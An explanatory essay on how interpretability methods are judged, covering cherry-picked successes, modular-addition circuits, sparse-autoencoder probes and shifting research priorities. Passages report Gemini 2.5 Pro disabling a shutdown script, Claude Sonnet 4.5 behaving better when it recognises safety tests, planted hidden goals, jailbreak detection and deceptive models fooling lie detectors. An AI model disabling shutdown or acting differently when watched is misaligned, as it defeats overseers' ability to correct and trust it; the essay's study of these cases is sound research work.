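Suppose that method B explains 60% of the simple subprocesses and 40% of the others. Overall, it explains 44% of subprocesses, twice as many as method A. But A explains 90% of the simple ones, so researchers who compared the methods only on simple cases would put their effort into the worse method. If more than about 54% of subprocesses were simple, A would be the better choice.

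Good evidence already supports the first two steps. Transcoder features picked out word pairs that single neurons missed, and the researcher and the program in Choi and colleagues' study tended to fail on the same neurons. The 23 hand-picked neurons in the Texas circuit are one illustration of the third step.

Researchers often have a good reason to choose an easy case. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to two-choice questions when the user announces a harmful purpose. Accuracy on 129 questions fell from 100% to 48.1%, and suppressing a single learned feature for refusal brought it back to 93%. They chose this behaviour because it is simple to trigger, easy to measure and unambiguous. Because they selected it for these qualities, it is a poor guide to how often one feature controls a refusal in ordinary conversation.

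### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 5 + 9 is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition with 113 in place of 12, and their account became a standard example of successful reverse engineering.

The network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. The network adds the angles with identities such as

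cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

so it has to multiply signals from the two numbers.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks use a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 9, the average lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 again. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 9, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different spacings. Small changes to a network's settings or its random starting weights could change which algorithm it learned. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures.

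The original explanation was correct for the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied, but it would be a mistake to assume that it held for every network trained on the same task. Finding the circles wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because both algorithms use them. A correct list of directions is therefore not always enough to determine what computation a network performs.

This case supports only part of the survey's warning. It shows that a detailed success may not be representative, even for a very simple task. But the methods did not fail, since researchers used similar ones to discover the second algorithm.

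### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined another kind of success in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Researchers often replace a network's activations with something simpler, such as a few principal components, and study the simplified model. If it gives the same answers as the original, it seems reasonable to explain the simplified model instead.

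Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on strings of nested brackets and on completing computer code, then simplified the models by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors together. The simplified models matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on tests of generalisation, such as deeper nesting. Sometimes the simplified model failed on new cases that the original handled. It also sometimes did better than the original, so a researcher who studied the simplified model would have overestimated the original's capabilities.

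A random sample of ordinary inputs would not have exposed the problem. Friedman and colleagues found it because they deliberately tested inputs unlike those they had used to build the explanation. One possible cause is that a direction with little variance on ordinary data matters more on unusual inputs, although their results could have a different cause.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

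Sparse autoencoders offer a better test of the whole warning because many researchers worked on them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) listed three promising practical results and noted that each came from a detailed study of a single example. They knew of only two studies that had found autoencoders unhelpful on practical tasks. One would expect such a record if researchers mostly published their best cases, but also if the method usually worked.

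They therefore collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. The classifiers had to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues expected learned features to help when training data were scarce or unreliable, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit noise. Their main comparison imitated someone who tries several methods and keeps the best:

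1. Train five kinds of standard classifier on the activations, and choose the one that does best on validation data.
2. Repeat the choice with an extra option, a linear probe on the 16 or 128 learned features that differ most between the two classes.
3. Compare the two choices on test data that played no part in either.

With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the candidate probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then reduced the training set to as few as two examples and made one class much rarer than the other. The autoencoder probe now scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but adding it still didn't improve the average test score. Compared directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, it did no better when some training labels were wrong. It often did worse when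 the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

The autoencoder probe did beat the alternatives on some tasks. An accurate paper about just one of those tasks could still have misled readers about how useful the method was.

A weakness of this comparison is that Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task, because the standard classifiers did best there. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, called this unfair. The commenter argued that a model might represent a concept with a few features at another layer, and that the wrong layer would hurt a probe's performance most if the probe was limited to a few features. The commenter also thought the results mattered little to someone who wanted autoencoders only to discover unexpected features.

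Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task with clear practical value, detecting requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on nearly as many from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

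An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream scored above 0.999 on the new data, where guessing scores 0.5. No single learned feature could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Both classifiers use a weighted sum, but the ordinary probe can weight every entry of the residual stream, whereas the other can use only a few learned features. The less restricted classifier performed better, as one would expect from the survey's argument about generality. Smith and colleagues also observed that autoencoders did better on simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern in computer code), than on subtle ones. This is some of the clearest evidence for the pattern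 that Räuker and colleagues feared.

The cause of the failure is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. The autoencoder may also have missed the relevant directions. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on the new data than a probe on the original activations, so the autoencoder lost some of the information.

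The autoencoder helped the researchers prepare the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The researchers then realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed this and other misleading clues. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates the autoencoder's contribution. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

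### Where the effort went

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do further basic research on them. A year later, Smith and colleagues wrote that the field was probably "over-invested" in sparse autoencoders.

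The team's later account of its mistake differs from the survey's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress by how well these reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. They couldn't tell what a better score meant for understanding a model. Such scores are averages over a lot of text, so nobody had cherry-picked them, but they can still mislead researchers if they measure the wrong quantity.

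Researchers also moved away from single neurons, the less general choice, and towards learned directions, a shift that the survey's example would not suggest. If simple successes had guided the field as Räuker and colleagues feared, the many interpretable neurons in image models should have kept researchers studying neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that hard cases misled the field instead. In Cammarata's view, researchers misread a few famous examples, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. They concluded that networks were tangled and that they had to train a second network before they could study the first. Cammarata blames much of the tangle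 on the old model's design. With newer design features but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise says that the belief that neurons were uninterpretable led much of the field to learned features.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that the choice of data affects how easy a network seems to interpret. Researchers originally wanted to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that are easy to interpret on ordinary text may be harder to interpret in those situations, much as Friedman and colleagues' simplified models were less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

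The evidence for the fourth step is therefore mixed. Researchers invested heavily in a method before they had tested it broadly, and it did worse on subtle concepts. But the method was more general than reading single neurons, and its developers had scientific reasons for choosing it. It is hard to say how much of the investment was due to cherry-picking, because we don't know what researchers would have done if every paper had reported its failures.

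### The broader case against reverse engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor sampling, because neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour comes from a great many weak interactions. They think researchers should not expect to explain an AI system neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.

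They also argue that a leading model is too large for a short explanation to capture its behaviour. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, it should have been possible to build a much smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out exceptions, and those are often the cases in which a system is dangerous.

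This is a strong argument against a short explanation of an entire model. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, because explaining how a model gets from Dallas to Austin doesn't require describing everything else the model can do. The point about exceptions still applies to particular behaviours, as Haiku's second route to the same answer showed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. The list includes pictures generated to activate single neurons, the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and sparse autoencoders. A DeepMind team also spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The team found components that seemed to be responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

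Each case is a real warning, but a list of failures, like a list of successes, doesn't show how often the methods work. The conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" would need a broader sample.

As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, a method that Hendrycks helped develop. It involves looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and changing those patterns to control a model. The patterns are usually directions, so the critique favours the more general kind of attribution in the survey's example, even though it rejects much of the field.

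### Why researchers start with simple cases

A natural defence is that sciences usually begin with systems simple enough to understand. Geneticists learned a great deal about inheritance from peas and fruit flies. Räuker and colleagues don't dispute this. They accept that individual successes can provide useful examples and specific insights, but they object to judging a method by them.

The defence is strongest when researchers move on to harder cases, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They study connections between learned features that look meaningful in the weights but are useless or harmful, because features have to share a limited number of dimensions. Their group first identified such connections in a toy model, where they could tell whether a connection belonged to the intended circuit from its effect on the prediction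 error. They had also seen many unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but couldn't confirm what these were. They then trained a one-layer transformer, which is more realistic than the toy model but still small enough to analyse in detail.

Small networks trained on modular addition show what can carry over to larger models. Researchers later found weekdays arranged in a circle in language models, and neurons in Llama whose responses to numbers repeat at regular intervals. The small networks were useful for suggesting what kind of representation to look for, but less reliable for predicting the algorithm, which could differ even between two small networks.

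Some defenders also think autoencoders deserve more time. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls them the best attempt so far to separate the concepts in a language model, but admits they didn't help in agarriga's own research. Kantamneni and colleagues accept in their blog post that ambitious work on autoencoders is still reasonable, but say this is different from believing that the current versions work well.

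### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's team has stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Since December 2025 it has recommended choosing a "proxy task" and trying the simplest methods first. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which many had hoped would find cleaner directions, did no better than this simple method.

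In another investigation, Google DeepMind's team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

One commenter on their post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda, Engels and colleagues grant that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and they suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

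Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to the growing needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output catches misbehaviour less reliably. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers.

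Anthropic's change of priorities is weak evidence that simple successes had misled it, because a laboratory that had judged its methods correctly might still have changed course when its needs changed. Google DeepMind's decision is stronger evidence, since the team explicitly connects it to poor results on practical tasks.

### Remedies and who uses them

Räuker and colleagues wanted random and adversarial tests, and they also wanted researchers to say explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases. Even a small random sample can be informative. In the invented example, method A has a true success rate of 22%, so on ten subprocesses chosen at random, it would succeed on five or more only about 5% of the time. A method with a true rate of 90% would almost never succeed on fewer than five.

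Subprocesses are hard to sample at random because nobody has a list of all the subprocesses in a language model, so circuit researchers still mostly choose their own tasks or prompts. Neurons are easy to list, and random samples of neurons and learned features are now common. Templeton and colleagues used them for Claude 3 Sonnet, as did Korznikov and colleagues for their sparse model.

A random sample of features can also mislead if every feature counts equally. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 features for a vector with 1,000 entries. 15,000 of the features each respond to one specific word pair, and the other 1,000 are unreadable but together reproduce the whole vector. About 94% of randomly chosen features would be readable, although the autoencoder could reconstruct the vector without the readable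 ones. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting a second average, which weights each feature by how often it is active.

Adversarial tests are good at showing how an explanation can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails. Huang and colleagues, for example, chose sentences likely to expose errors in descriptions of neurons, and Drori pruned a model on a nonsense task. Treating a striking failure as typical can be a mistake, and if Cammarata is right, the neuron for cats and cars is an example.

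Some researchers now publish failure rates. Lindsey and colleagues gave a rough estimate for their attribution graphs, and Kantamneni and colleagues reported averages over all 113 tasks. Showing how widely the practice has spread would require a count across many papers.

A high success rate is weak evidence for a method that would find equally convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance matches. The paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against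 specific alternatives. In modular addition, for example, a network that averages the two numbers' points on a circle would give a weaker signal when the numbers are far apart, while one that adds their angles would not.

Räuker and colleagues also endorsed a more practical test, in which one person plants a flaw in a network and another tries to find it with an interpretability method. Because the flaw is known, a plausible explanation that misses it gets no credit. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a language model and had other researchers who did not know the goal try to discover it.

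Anthropic has since automated this type of test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. They gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. The method doesn't attribute features to neurons or directions, so it is hard to compare with explanations of either on readability scores, but researchers can test all three on whether they help find a planted flaw.

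Planted flaws may still be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Google DeepMind's team is enthusiastic about this kind of test but warns that models built with a particular flaw can have quirks that don't carry over to leading models. It also gives a similar warning about proxy tasks in general. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people without admitting it.

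There is still no common standard for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a single framework for doing so. They say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient to find the failures that behavioural tests miss.
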